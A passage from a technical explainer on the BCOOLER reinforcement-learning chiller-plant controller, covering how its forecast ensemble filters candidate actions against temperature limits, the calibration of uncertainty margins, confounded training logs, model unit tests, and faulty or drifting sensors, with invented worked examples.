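2. From the actions that remain, choose the one with the lowest μE(a).

Here μc(a) is the average forecast of the highest reading, u is the limit, and μE(a) is the average forecast of power use. For a lower limit, the inequality is reversed. The real program also added a margin where the networks' forecasts differed, and occasionally tried an action other than the one that appeared best.

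Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F, and there are four candidates with these invented forecasts:

| Candidate | Highest water temperature (°F) | Average power (kW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.0 | 410 | Kept |
| B | 44.6 | 395 | Kept and chosen |
| C | 45.4 | 380 | Removed |
| D | 44.5 | 400 | Kept |

C uses the least power, but the program removes it regardless of the saving because 45.4 is over the limit. B uses the least of the other three, so the program sends B to the plant. A controller that penalized violations instead might have chosen C if the penalty was worth less than 15 kW.

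Forecast errors have different consequences for B and C. If C's true maximum would have been 44.9, the filter was wrong to remove it, and the plant uses 15 kW more than necessary. If B's true maximum is 45.1, the water exceeds the limit.

B is also closer to the limit than A or D. This will often happen when warmer water saves energy, because the permitted action that uses the least energy tends to be one that only just passes. A longer list of candidates adds to the risk. Suppose a fifth candidate, E, would actually produce 45.7°F, but the networks forecast 44.9°F and 375 kW. E passes the filter and beats B. Among 100,000 candidates, some temperature forecasts may well be this far off. The program sends only one action, so a single bad temperature forecast is enough to cause a violation if that action also has the lowest power forecast of those that pass. A low average error over the whole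 list is therefore weak evidence that the forecast for the chosen action is accurate.

### Why BCOOLER searched instead of using a policy network

Many reinforcement learning systems have a policy network, which takes the sensor readings and can output an action almost at once, without needing a list of candidates. Luo and colleagues decided against one because the limits were numerous and complex. They found it difficult to build a network whose outputs would satisfy every limit, and training it would have required carefully tuning how much weight to give each limit relative to energy use.

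The program searched over candidate actions and checked each one against the limits after the networks had made their forecasts. The team therefore didn't have to teach the controller to comply, and an engineer could change a limit without retraining the networks. A policy network trained under the old limit might have kept proposing actions that broke the new one until the team retrained it.

According to Dalal and colleagues, unsafe actions are simpler to remove when the number of possible actions is finite. Continuous settings allow infinitely many actions, so no program can test each one. BCOOLER sampled a few values for each setting to get a finite number of actions. Dalal and colleagues kept the settings continuous and added a final calculation that makes the smallest change needed to bring a policy network's action within the limits.

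For example, suppose the network outputs a chiller setpoint of 47°F, and the supply water is forecast to be 45.6°F, which is 0.6 degrees over the limit. If each degree of setpoint changes the supply water by 0.8 degrees, the calculation lowers the setpoint by 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 degrees, to 46.25°F.

In its simplest form, this calculation assumes that no more than one limit constrains the action at a time. That assumption is doubtful for a chiller plant, since BCOOLER had dozens of limits that could interact. The method also relies on small adjustments, but a plant can only run a whole number of pumps. A search handles whole numbers and combinations of limits without special treatment, but its list of candidate actions grows with every added setting.

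### What the guarantee covers

BCOOLER's observation constraints hold if its forecasts are accurate enough, though no forecast of a building is exact. In the example, B stays within its limit as long as its true maximum is no more than 0.4 degrees above the forecast. Errors in the forecasts for the other candidates affect compliance only if they lead the program to choose one that breaks its limit.

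How often B breaks the limit depends on the usual size of the forecast errors. The networks learned by minimizing squared error, which pushes forecasts towards the average outcome, so an action with a forecast of exactly 45°F might exceed 45 about half the time. If the errors follow a bell curve, B will exceed the limit about 16 percent of the time with a standard deviation of 0.4 degrees, and about 2 percent of the time with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. The real rates would be higher if the search favors actions whose temperatures the networks underestimate.

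Requiring an action to be safe under every plausible model is stricter than checking only the average forecast, but it can be hard to compute. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (2017), which uses data center cooling as an example, suggests that checking the average may be sufficient if the true system is close to the average model, for instance when the same action in the same state nearly always has the same result. A Google data center with a steady load comes closer to meeting this condition than a shopping center, where a crowd can arrive within the 15 minutes that a forecast covers. The average-only filter is therefore easier to justify for the 2016 design than for BCOOLER.

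The guarantee also depended on the plant carrying out the action the networks had evaluated. If the BMS altered the action, the forecast no longer applied. The altered action might be safer for the equipment but still push another reading over its limit.

Even with perfect forecasts, a filter can find a safe action only if one exists. The 2017 work notes that a data center can generally keep its air cool enough, at high expense, by setting fans and water flow very high. A plant with that much spare capacity nearly always has a safe candidate. BCOOLER's sites could lack that margin on a hot afternoon. A perfect filter would then remove every candidate and return control to the SOO, which would have the same chillers and weather to work with.

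## Rejecting actions the models are unsure about

BCOOLER measured how much its ten networks' forecasts differed for each candidate action, because a forecast is more likely to be wrong when the networks differ. The average forecast doesn't show this difference, since two actions can have the same average even if the individual forecasts are close together for one and far apart for the other. BCOOLER used the measurement both to enforce limits and to choose among the permitted actions. The 2018 data center controller also rejected actions in which it had low confidence.

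### Measuring disagreement

For each candidate action, BCOOLER's ten networks produce ten forecasts of every quantity, f₁ to f₁₀. The program reduces them to a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ:

μ = (f₁ + … + f₁₀) / 10

σ = √[((f₁ − μ)² + … + (f₁₀ − μ)²) / 10]

In the earlier example, the supply water must stay at or below 45°F. Suppose the networks' forecasts for candidate B are 43.5, 43.7, 44.0, 44.2, 44.5, 44.7, 45.0, 45.2, 45.5 and 45.7°F. Their mean is 44.6°F and their standard deviation is about 0.7°F. The mean is within the limit, but three of the ten forecasts exceed it.

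Networks that start out identical and train on the same data in the same order will always agree, so engineers have to make them differ. In the 2017 patent, Evans and colleagues do this by training each network on its own random sample of the log, in which the same example can appear more than once. If the program draws N times from a log of N examples, it misses any particular example with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37 percent, so each network trains on about 63 percent of the log. The patent also allows the networks to have different architectures.

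BCOOLER's networks had the same architecture and training data, but each started with different random weights and received the data in a different order. Predictions from networks trained this way tend to be close where the training data has many similar examples and to diverge where it has few.

This method comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, who also worked at DeepMind. They found that random starting weights and shuffled data were enough, and that resampling the data made their results worse. Resampling leaves each model without about 37 percent of the examples. That would have hurt BCOOLER, which collected only about 10,000 examples a month, more than the 2018 system, whose training data grew to more than 80 million.

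### Cutoffs, margins and penalties

Gamble and Gao give no formula or cutoff for the 2018 controller's confidence test. They write only that it measured confidence that an action was "good", which could mean that the action saved energy, stayed within the operating limits, or both.

A simple cutoff can reject actions whose uncertainty is harmless. Suppose the networks forecast a maximum water temperature of 41°F for some action, with a deviation of 2 degrees. The water is unlikely to exceed 45°F, but a rule that rejects every action with a deviation above 1 degree would still discard this one.

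BCOOLER's filter combined the deviation with the distance to the limit. It kept an action only if:

μc + ασc ≤ u

Here μc and σc are the mean and standard deviation of the forecast reading, u is the upper limit, and α sets the width of the margin. The team used α = 1. The action with a forecast of 41°F passes because 41 + 2 = 43, which is within the upper limit. For a lower limit, the cautious choice is to subtract the margin.

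The program used the deviation in the power forecasts to rank the permitted actions. Most of the time it chose the action with the lowest μE + ασE, where μE and σE are the mean and deviation of the forecast power. This choice, called exploitation, penalizes actions whose savings are uncertain, which keeps the controller closer to operation it has data about. The penalty is the "Ensemble Regularization" in BCOOLER's name. In the remaining cycles, the program explored by subtracting the deviation instead, which favored uncertain actions.

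Evans and colleagues describe the same penalty and bonus for forecasts of power usage effectiveness. They don't specify a margin for the operating limits, so the evidence for that safeguard comes from BCOOLER.

The invented deviations below change the outcome of the earlier example:

| Candidate | Temperature plus deviation (°F) | Filter | Power plus deviation, for exploiting (kW) | Power minus deviation, for exploring (kW) |
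|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.0 + 0.3 = 44.3 | Kept | 410 + 10 = 420 | 400 |
| B | 44.6 + 0.7 = 45.3 | Removed | – | – |
| D | 44.5 + 0.3 = 44.8 | Kept | 400 + 25 = 425 | 375 |

The program chose B when the filter used only the mean forecast, but the margin now puts B over the limit. C still fails. When exploiting, the program chooses A, because A's 420 is less than D's 425, even though D's mean power forecast is 10 kW lower. If the mean forecasts are right, A uses 15 kW more than B would have. The temperature margin adds 5 kW of that by ruling out B, which leaves D with the lowest mean forecast, and the penalty on D's uncertain power use adds the other 10 kW.

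In Luo and colleagues' algorithm, the same α applies to the temperature margin, the power penalty and the exploration bonus. Raising α to 2 would remove D as well, since 44.5 + 0.6 = 45.1, but it would also double the penalty and the bonus. To make only the limits stricter, an engineer would need a separate constant for the filter.

### Exploring within the limits

BCOOLER explored in 5 percent of cycles, or about 14 times in a full day of control. It did so to collect data on settings that the log seldom contained. When exploring, the program picks at random among the permitted actions, with this probability for action i:

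P(i) = exp(β × scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β × scoreⱼ)

The score is −μE + ασE, so it is higher when forecast power is low or uncertain. A larger β favors high scores more strongly, and the team set β to 0.01. If the scores are in kilowatts, D scores −375 and A scores −400. D is then e^0.25, or about 1.28, times as likely to be chosen as A, so its probability is about 0.56.

This preference is weak, especially when the list is long. An action that scores 100 kW better than another is only 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. If 50,000 actions pass the filter, one that scores 100 kW better than all the rest has about a 1 in 18,000 chance of being chosen. Exploration would then be close to a random draw from the permitted actions, most of which are near the plant's current settings.

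Luo and colleagues don't state the units of the score. Their networks trained on normalized values, and scores on that scale would make the draw almost completely random, whereas scores in watts would make D's probability nearly 1.

Exploratory actions must pass the same filter as all the others, including its margin, so the program uses optimistic estimates only for energy, never for the limits. Luo and colleagues found published methods that used ensemble disagreement either as a penalty or as a bonus, but none that combined the two in this way.

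Filtering is still harder when BCOOLER explores. Actions with uncertain power forecasts are often rare in the log, so their temperature forecasts may be poor too. The filter adds a wide margin only if the networks also disagree about the temperature. D has a power deviation of 25 kW but a temperature deviation of only 0.3 degrees, and it passes. If the networks agree on a wrong temperature for D, the filter can't correct the error.

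### How much protection one deviation gives

Suppose the forecast errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with the same standard deviation as the ensemble. If μc + σc is exactly 45°F for an action, the true maximum has about a 16 percent chance of exceeding 45°F, because it would have to be more than one standard deviation above the forecast. Without the σc margin, an action with a forecast of exactly 45°F would be allowed, and the true maximum would exceed 45°F half the time.

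| α | Chance that an action at the edge of the margin breaks its limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

Actions further from the edge are safer. D's forecast is 0.5 degrees below the limit, or 1.7 standard deviations, so its chance of exceeding 45°F is about 5 percent. A's chance is less than 0.1 percent. But minimizing energy tends to push the controller towards the edge, and an action can be at the edge of more than one limit. If it is at the edge of two and the errors are independent, the chance of breaking at least one is 29 percent.

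A 16 percent risk may be acceptable for a comfort limit, since the team permitted small violations, but it is high for a limit that protects a machine. In the trials, BCOOLER met most of its observation constraints about as often as the SOO did. That result also depended on fixed rules and later changes to the limits, so it doesn't show how much the margin contributed.

Luo and colleagues don't explain why they chose α = 1. Comparing values would have meant running two versions of the controller side by side for a long time, which was not feasible during the trials.

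Simulations suggest that the choice of multiple can matter a great deal. In simulated walking and hopping tasks, *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) reduced the predicted value of each situation by a multiple of the ensemble's deviation. Raising the multiple from 0 to 1 lowered the score from 82.5 to 77.4 on one walking task and from 58.1 to 13.7 on one hopping task. Each version was run only once, and the penalty was meant to improve performance, not to enforce limits. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that one value of α suited all 24 of BCOOLER's observation constraints, which covered different kinds of readings.

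### Errors that disagreement doesn't reveal

The 16 percent figure holds only if the ensemble's deviation is calibrated, meaning it matches the usual size of the errors. There are several reasons to expect BCOOLER's deviation to be too small.

One limitation is that disagreement between the networks doesn't measure randomness in the plant itself. Suppose that in certain conditions the water peaks at 44.2°F if the shopping center stays quiet and at 45.6°F if a crowd arrives. Both are equally likely, and the sensor readings don't indicate which will happen. Networks trained on squared error learn the average outcome, so with enough data all ten forecast about 44.9°F and their deviation is close to zero. The action passes the filter but breaks the limit half the time. More data brings the forecasts closer together and narrows the margin, but doesn't make the crowds more predictable.

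Lakshminarayanan and colleagues addressed this by training each network to predict a variance as well as an average. BCOOLER used their ensemble method but trained the networks on squared error alone, a simpler approach that Lakshminarayanan's group had tested and found inferior. In their test on a dataset of songs and release years, intervals based on the spread of five networks trained this way should have contained 80 percent of the true values but contained only 20 percent. If the errors followed a bell curve, they were about five times as large as the spread implied.

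With the same mismatch in a chiller plant, an action at the edge of BCOOLER's margin would break its limit about 42 percent of the time instead of 16. Release years are probably harder to predict than water temperatures, so the real mismatch may have been much smaller. BCOOLER also had ten networks instead of five, but the extra networks probably wouldn't have solved the problem. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues scored forecasts of house prices by how well they allowed for the true values, with lower scores being better. Going from five networks to ten improved the score from 17.3 to 10.6, but a single network that forecast its own variance scored 2.6.

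*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) found a similar problem in learned control, using an ensemble of networks that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. The networks' disagreement ranked forecasts well by reliability, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps ahead. But the errors were larger than the disagreement implied, even at one step. At 100 steps, only 4.6 percent of errors were within one standard deviation, compared with the 68 percent expected from a calibrated normal distribution.

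The figure at 100 steps doesn't apply to BCOOLER, which forecast the whole 15 minutes at once. The robot software fed the average forecast back into every network at each step, so the spread did not grow as errors accumulated. The robot's networks also shared most of their layers, while BCOOLER's ten networks were separate. Singh's single-step result is the closer comparison, although it comes from one robot and one dataset.

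Good ranking is more useful for choosing among permitted actions than for enforcing limits. If the deviations are all too small by the same factor, the controller can still use them to avoid the least certain power forecasts, and a mistake there only wastes energy. But the filter compares the deviation with a fixed number of degrees, so the deviation's size matters. Multiplying the deviation by a correction factor can help. In Singh's tests, this corrected the share of errors within one deviation but not within two, so large errors were still more common than the corrected deviation implied.

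Measuring disagreement also doesn't reveal errors that all the networks share. BCOOLER's ten networks learned from the same log and the same sensors. If a temperature sensor has always read a degree low, they all learn to predict its low readings. They would also agree if they all ignored a setting that matters, because each would predict that changing it has no effect.

The evidence is mixed on whether disagreement between models rises in unfamiliar situations. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters, and the ensembles' predictions correctly became much less certain. High-confidence predictions were also more accurate, which supports discarding low-confidence actions.

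*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, a 2026 study of models that predict the results of actions, found that disagreement among predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with error in situations similar to the training data, but only 0.03 when the data came from random actions. BCOOLER mostly proposed small changes from current settings, which probably kept many candidate actions similar to its training data, but it also proposed a few large changes.

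*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that uncertainty estimates calibrated overall may not be calibrated in rare cases that are critical for safety. For a chiller plant, a deviation that is calibrated over three months could be much too small on the few hottest afternoons. The survey recommends comparing a model's uncertainty just before a violation with its uncertainty in situations that are unfamiliar but harmless.

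### Choosing one action from 100,000

Even a calibrated deviation would leave a problem, because BCOOLER doesn't choose actions at random. Its search favors candidates whose temperatures the networks underestimate, as the earlier example showed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes more generally how a program that searches for the best predicted result can find and exploit the model's blind spots.

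Suppose 10,000 candidates would really take the water to 45.5°F. The forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees, and the ensemble's deviation is also 0.3, so the ensemble is perfectly calibrated. To pass the filter, a candidate needs a forecast of 44.7°F or lower, which is 0.8 degrees below the truth. About 0.4 percent of forecasts are that much too low, so about 38 candidates pass. If these use less power than every candidate that would really meet the limit, the program chooses one of them and violates the limit.

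This calculation treats the errors as independent, which exaggerates the danger. Similar candidates usually have similar errors, so a list of 100,000 gives far fewer than 100,000 separate chances of a mistake. The ensemble's deviation can also be wrong, because an estimate of spread from ten values is typically off by about a quarter, and the search favors candidates whose deviation is underestimated. Candidate E in the earlier example was forecast to reach 44.9°F but would actually reach 45.7°F. It now passes only if the networks' deviation is 0.1 degrees or less, which means nearly all of them have made the same mistake.

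Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured this effect in simulations that included designing a water network and running a chemical reactor. They set a fixed safety margin that was wide enough for about 90 percent of randomly chosen inputs. In the worst case, it was wide enough for only 17 percent of the decisions the optimizer chose.

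They also prove that widening such a margin may not help. In their example, a decision consists of two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1. The real limit is u + v ≤ 1, but the model leaves out u and checks only that v ≤ 1, so its error equals u. A margin of 0.8 changes the check to v ≤ 0.2, which allows for the error at 80 percent of random points. But if the optimizer is set to maximize both numbers, it chooses u = 1 and v = 0.2, and the real total is 1.2. Every margin below 1 fails in this way, because the optimizer always chooses u = 1, where the model's error is largest.

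BCOOLER's margin varied by candidate, so it could have avoided this problem if the networks disagreed most where they were most wrong. But in Thind and colleagues' example, every network trained without u would make the same error, so the margin would be close to zero.

To fix this, they set the margin using the decisions the optimizer actually chooses. They run the optimizer on a sample of problems, check each result against the real limit, and accept a margin only if few enough fail. In their tests on new problems, every accepted margin kept the failure rate at or below its target.

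BCOOLER produced the data for a similar check as it ran. Over about 45 days of control at each site, it chose roughly 13,000 actions, and sensors recorded the results. Engineers could count how often a reading exceeded the forecast by more than one standard deviation, with separate counts for hot afternoons and exploratory actions. A share well above 16 percent would show that the margin was too narrow for the actions BCOOLER took. Luo and colleagues report how often the readings met their limits, but not this comparison.

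Daily retraining gave BCOOLER some protection against repeated mistakes. When it chose an action because of a bad forecast, the resulting readings went into the log, and the next day's networks could learn from them. Until then the networks did not change, so BCOOLER could make the same mistake five minutes later. Retraining also makes the margin harder to check, because a count made over several weeks comes from networks that the team has since replaced.

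## Training data, model tests and faulty sensors

BCOOLER's filter and safety margin both depended on networks trained on the plant's log, which recorded settings and sensor readings every five minutes. The team had no simulator accurate enough to supply more examples. A network could therefore learn something false about the plant if the settings in the log hardly varied or if the sensors were wrong, and the team ran into both problems.

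### A log in which the settings hardly changed

The project started with less than a year of data from the sequence of operations (SOO). The SOO is deterministic, so it always chooses the same settings under the same conditions, and Luo and colleagues found that many settings stayed the same throughout the log. When they varied the settings they gave to a network, its forecasts often didn't change. The network was using only the sensor readings. Its average error was still low because most logged examples used the same settings.

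Suppose an invented plant's power use, in kW, is:

power = 100 + 0.5 × load − 10 × (setpoint − 44)

Here the load is in tons and the setpoint is the chilled water temperature in °F. If the SOO always uses 44°F, the last term is zero in every row of the log, and a network that has learned only "100 + 0.5 × load" fits the log perfectly. At 47°F the plant would use 30 kW less, but the network forecasts no saving, and another ten years of logs at 44°F would not correct the error.

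Settings that do change can cause the same problem if they always change together. Suppose each chiller uses 150 kW, each condenser water pump uses 30 kW, and the SOO always runs one pump per chiller. A network would fit the resulting log equally well by learning either 150 kW per chiller and 30 kW per pump, or 180 kW per chiller and nothing per pump. In the second case, it predicts that an extra pump will use no energy.

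*ThermoForce* (Wang, 2026) explains that feedback is another cause. A thermostat turns up the cooling because a room is warm, so the cooling in the log depends on the temperature it is supposed to explain. A model fitted to such a log can reproduce the temperatures and still estimate that cooling has almost no effect on them.

Wang tested several models in simulated buildings, using pairs of runs that differed only in their temperature setpoints. In a cold climate, a simple physical model fitted to ordinary operation forecast the temperature best, with a typical error of 0.76°C. But its error in forecasting the effect of a different setpoint was 1.36°C, compared with 0.75°C for Wang's own design. In a hot climate, the same kind of model predicted the direction of the effect correctly in only 1 percent of time steps, although it was also the worst at ordinary forecasting in that climate.

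Low forecast error is therefore weak evidence that a network can filter actions. To filter them, the network must predict how their results differ, and one that doesn't use the settings gives every action the same forecast. The small error that Gao reported for the 2014 network is limited in a similar way, because it came from forecasts for settings the data center had actually used.

### Testing how a forecast responds to a setting

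BCOOLER's team wrote tests to expose this fault. They called them unit tests, after the small checks with known answers that programmers use. Each test began with a relationship that cooling engineers knew about and that the team could confirm in the historical data.

One such relationship was between the number of chillers and power use. Engineers knew that running too many chillers at a low load wastes energy. To measure the effect, the team compared the power used by one and two chillers in data from similar weather. Two chillers used more power than one at about 200 tons but less at 800 tons.

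The team then took the logged inputs from a single moment, changed one setting, and left the rest alone. For example, if two chillers were running at 200 tons, changing the input from two chillers to one should lower the forecast of power use, but at 800 tons the same change should raise it. A network that had learned only that more machines use more power would get the 800-ton case wrong. The early networks' forecasts did not change in response. In another test, the team moved a chiller setpoint of 42°F up or down by half a degree and compared the change in forecast energy use with the expected change.

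The team eventually had a few dozen relationships and generated tests from them automatically. There were soon too many to inspect one by one, so they combined the results into a single score:

score = average over relationships of (average over data points of |forecast change − expected change| / norm)

A lower score is better. The norm puts different quantities, such as temperatures and flow rates, on a comparable scale. For most relationships it was the standard deviation of the true trend. For energy, the team chose a constant by hand, because most of the variation in energy use came from the weather and dividing by it would have made errors about the settings look small.

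For example, suppose raising the chiller setpoint should cut power by 4 kW, but the network forecasts a cut of 1 kW. Adding a pump should increase power by 30 kW, but the network forecasts no change. With a norm of 20 kW, the errors are 3/20 = 0.15 and 30/20 = 1.5, which average about 0.83.

This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. It was a much better guide than ordinary forecast error, but an average can hide a large error on one important relationship. Suppose model A has an error of 0.3 on each of 30 relationships, while model B has 0.2 on 29 of them and 2.0 on the last. B's average error is 0.26, which is better than A's 0.30. But if the last relationship is the effect of a chiller setpoint on the supply water, B is the worse model for keeping the water within its limit. Setting a maximum error for each relationship that affects a limit would prevent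 this, but Luo and colleagues don't mention doing so.

The tests were meant to expose weaknesses in the log, but they also relied partly on it. If the SOO sometimes ran two chillers at 200 tons, something probably caused it to, such as a recent drop in load, and that cause may also have affected power use. The engineers' knowledge helped to prevent some mistakes of this kind. Each test also changed only one setting, whereas BCOOLER could change twelve at once.

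### Fewer inputs, and different ones for each output

After the tests showed that the networks were not using the settings, the team changed the networks' inputs. For each group of outputs, they started with the few settings that directly affected it, then added a handful of sensor readings that had proved important for the forecasts and were not strong confounders. A confounder here is a quantity that changes along with both the setting and the outcome, such as the building's load. When the load rises, the SOO runs more machines and the plant uses more power. A network given several readings that follow the load can forecast power from them without using the number of machines.

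The team kept 50 of the 176 available measurements, and the networks did significantly better on the unit tests. The team also divided each network into towers, with separate inputs for different groups of outputs. On a selection of the tests, this version came much closer to the expected changes than the one without towers. More complicated inputs, such as nonlinear combinations of readings, added little.

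These changes sometimes raised the mean squared error of the ordinary forecasts, because a reading that makes a network rely less on the settings can still help predict the next 15 minutes. The team accepted the larger errors to get networks that responded properly to the settings.

Removing inputs can make a candidate more likely to break a limit. If a candidate's water temperature is forecast to peak 0.4°F below its limit and the forecast errors follow a bell curve, raising their standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.3°F increases the chance of breaking the limit from about 2 percent to about 9 percent. But the smaller error of a network that ignores the settings applies only to settings the SOO normally used, so it cannot be used to estimate how wrong the forecast would be for a setting the SOO had never tried.

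### Leaving out the SOO's data

Even with these changes, the networks did not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected total energy use, although the pumps use a lot of power. So the team trained only on data from when BCOOLER was in control, leaving out the SOO's data even though there was about ten times as much of it.

Luo and colleagues hypothesize that this helped because the SOO's fixed rules tied the number of pumps too closely to other quantities for a network to separate their effects. For example, if the rules always ran one pump per chiller, a network could not distinguish the effect of the pumps from that of the chillers. BCOOLER's own log contained a wider range of settings, partly because BCOOLER explored. The team had no opportunity to measure how much this change contributed by itself.

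Koch, Krug and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *BuilDyn*, using a simulated heated building. They trained one model on a year of data from an ordinary controller set to 22°C, and another on a year in which the heating repeatedly ramped up and down between its minimum and maximum. They then started the building at various temperatures, applied different levels of heating, and checked whether each model forecast the right direction of change over the next 15 minutes. The first model was right 76 percent of the time and the second 96 percent. A third model, trained on many buildings under ordinary control, was right only 54 percent of the time, so more data of the same kind did not make up for the lack of varied settings.

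The comparison covers one building on one winter day, with a single control. Its ramps also varied the heating far more than would normally be acceptable in an occupied building. BCOOLER's data came from a working plant that had to stay within the limits, so its advantage over the SOO's data may have been smaller.

BCOOLER's actions could also create correlations in its log. In 95 percent of cycles, BCOOLER calculated its preferred action from the sensor readings. If it ran an extra pump on every humid day, the pump's effect would be hard to separate from the humidity's when training the next network. Random sampling of the candidates and daily retraining added some variety, and exploration added more.

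Leaving out the SOO's data had two other drawbacks. New data came slowly, at about 300 examples per day of control. If BCOOLER controls the plant on alternate days, it collects only about 3,000 examples in three weeks, and the facility manager expected it to match the SOO within a few weeks. The SOO's log may also have covered weather in which BCOOLER had not yet run. On the first very hot day, networks trained without that log would have to make forecasts with no similar days in their training data, even if the SOO had controlled the plant on such days the previous summer.

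Wang's design uses both kinds of data. One model forecasts how the temperature would change without heating or cooling. A much smaller model, fitted to one to three days of data from deliberately varied control, adds the effect of the equipment. Its structure fixes the direction of that effect, so more cooling can never raise the forecast temperature. This constraint would be harder to apply to BCOOLER's energy forecasts because the same action can raise or lower power use. For example, running a second chiller increases it at 200 tons of cooling but reduces it at 800.

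### Bad readings

Training data with varied settings is of little use if the sensor readings are wrong. At the start of the collaboration, the team went through the historical and current data with Trane. They found missing readings, physically implausible values, sudden jumps, sensors stuck on one value, and sensors that used different units from the constants in the constraint definitions. They recalculated some of the faulty values or inferred them from other measurements, and dropped the rest from the training data. The team used the faults found at the first site as a checklist for the second, where the work went much faster.

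A mismatch in units is hard to find by testing the networks, because before training the program rescaled each quantity they had to forecast, using that quantity's average and standard deviation. A network therefore learns equally well whether a temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The error matters only when the program compares the forecast with a limit. An upper limit meant in Fahrenheit never takes effect on a sensor that reports in Celsius, and this mistake produces no symptom. An upper limit of 7, meant in Celsius, rejects every action if the sensor reports about 45°F. Engineers soon notice this mistake because BCOOLER has no candidates left.

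Similar faults appeared while BCOOLER was running, and automatic checks caught many of them. For example, if a reading was missing from the current five-minute window, the program could fill a small gap with an earlier reading, up to a time limit that engineers set. In the 2017 patent, Evans and colleagues propose replacing missing data from data centers with an average and removing data with invalid values of power usage effectiveness (PUE).

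When the plant is under stress, an earlier reading is usually a better substitute for a missing one than an average. If the water averages 44°F but was 48°F five minutes ago, filling the gap with 44°F would hide a problem. But even a recent reading can be misleading if the temperature is rising quickly or the gap lasts too long.

The team discovered other faults only by watching BCOOLER closely, or after the plant had switched from it back to the SOO. Luo and colleagues don't say which faults these were. A stuck sensor could easily have escaped a simple check, because its readings are neither missing nor implausible. If the sensor for a 45°F limit sticks at 44°F, the log shows no violations, however warm the water gets. If enough of these readings enter the training data, a network can also learn that no setting affects the temperature.

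### Drifting sensors and aging equipment

Temperature sensors can also drift gradually from their original calibration, and their readings jump when a technician recalibrates them. Luo and colleagues looked for drift when only one chiller was running. All the water in the common pipe then comes from that chiller, so the chiller's sensor and the pipe's sensor should read about the same. Small differences are normal because the sensors are in slightly different places, but some were larger than expected, and one plot shows a large jump after the chiller sensors were recalibrated.

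Chillers lose capacity and efficiency over months or years as scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion build up on their heat exchangers. Cleaning restores the efficiency at once. A network trained on data from a clean chiller may forecast that the chiller can hold 45°F on a hot afternoon when fouling has made this impossible. During the live experiment, engineers also made several changes to the software that turned BCOOLER's actions into equipment commands, so the same action could have a different effect from the one in the log.

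Wrong sensor readings sometimes do little harm. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated 20 rooms in which a controller increased ventilation when a carbon dioxide sensor reached 1,000 parts per million. Its decisions differed from those of a controller given the true values in 2.6 percent of steps with normal sensor drift, and in 7 percent with eight times the drift. In both cases air quality, energy use and comfort were almost unchanged.

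The mistakes at normal drift were evenly split between unnecessary ventilation and missed ventilation, so they largely canceled out. The simulated controller also followed a simple threshold, whereas BCOOLER searched for the action that used the least energy, which often brought a reading right up to its limit. If that sensor had a constant error, the mistakes would all be in the same direction.

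### Setting 47°F to get 45°F

Luo and colleagues list a response to miscalibrated sensors among the improvements BCOOLER discovered. In the case described earlier, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the master sensor on the main supply pipe. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the master reading to its 45°F limit.

BCOOLER needed no special method for this because its networks learned the 2-degree difference while training to predict the master reading that followed each setpoint. The warmer water saved energy, and the reading stayed within the limit.

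Whether the water itself complied depends on which sensor was wrong, and Luo and colleagues don't say. These are the real temperatures under three possibilities:

| Source of the 2°F difference | Real temperature at a setpoint of 45°F | Real temperature at a setpoint of 47°F |
|---|---|---|
| Chiller sensor reads 2°F high | 43°F | 45°F |
| Chiller sensor reads 1°F high, master 1°F low | 44°F | 46°F |
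| Master sensor reads 2°F low | 45°F | 47°F |

At a setpoint of 47°F, the chiller sensor reads 47 and the master reads 45 in every row. The energy savings would also look about the same, because the water is always 2 degrees warmer than at the lower setpoint. But in the last row the original setpoint was already right, so BCOOLER has broken the managers' limit by 2 degrees.

An observation constraint limits a sensor's reading, so it limits the water temperature only if the sensor is accurate. BCOOLER's other safeguards don't help if the master sensor has always read low. The networks can still forecast its reading accurately and agree with one another. They can also pass a unit test, because raising the setpoint by one degree still raises the reading by about one degree. The records would show full compliance even when the water was too warm.

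The direction of the error matters because BCOOLER saves energy by using warmer water. If the master sensor slowly drifts low, BCOOLER can gradually raise the real temperature, and each increase looks like an efficiency gain. If the sensor drifts high, BCOOLER overcools the water, which wastes energy but keeps the temperature within the upper limit.

A rule that holds every chiller at 45°F is unaffected if the master sensor drifts, but, unlike BCOOLER, it can't correct for a chiller sensor that reads low. BCOOLER's correction was therefore an improvement if the master sensor was more reliable than the chiller sensor, but it also made the master sensor's calibration more important.

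Watching the master sensor alone would not reveal its error, because BCOOLER brought the reading up to 45°F whether the sensor was right or wrong. *BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination* (Chahine and Noura, 2026) describes a similar problem in ordinary control loops. When a sensor reads wrongly, the controller adjusts the equipment until the reading returns to its target. The sensor then looks normal, and the fault shows up in related measurements, such as other temperatures or the position of a valve.

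Chahine and Noura detect faulty sensors by predicting each temperature from related measurements and looking for readings that disagree with the prediction. They tested the method on simulated air-handling equipment with errors of 2 and 4°C in the supply air sensor. It scored at least 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is no better than chance. In every test, it ranked the faulty sensor first or second among the suspects.

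The smallest error they tested was 2°C (3.6°F), nearly twice the difference in BCOOLER's case and therefore easier to detect. They also trained their models on data known to be free of faults. If a plant's master sensor has been wrong since the log began, a model trained on that log will treat the error as normal.

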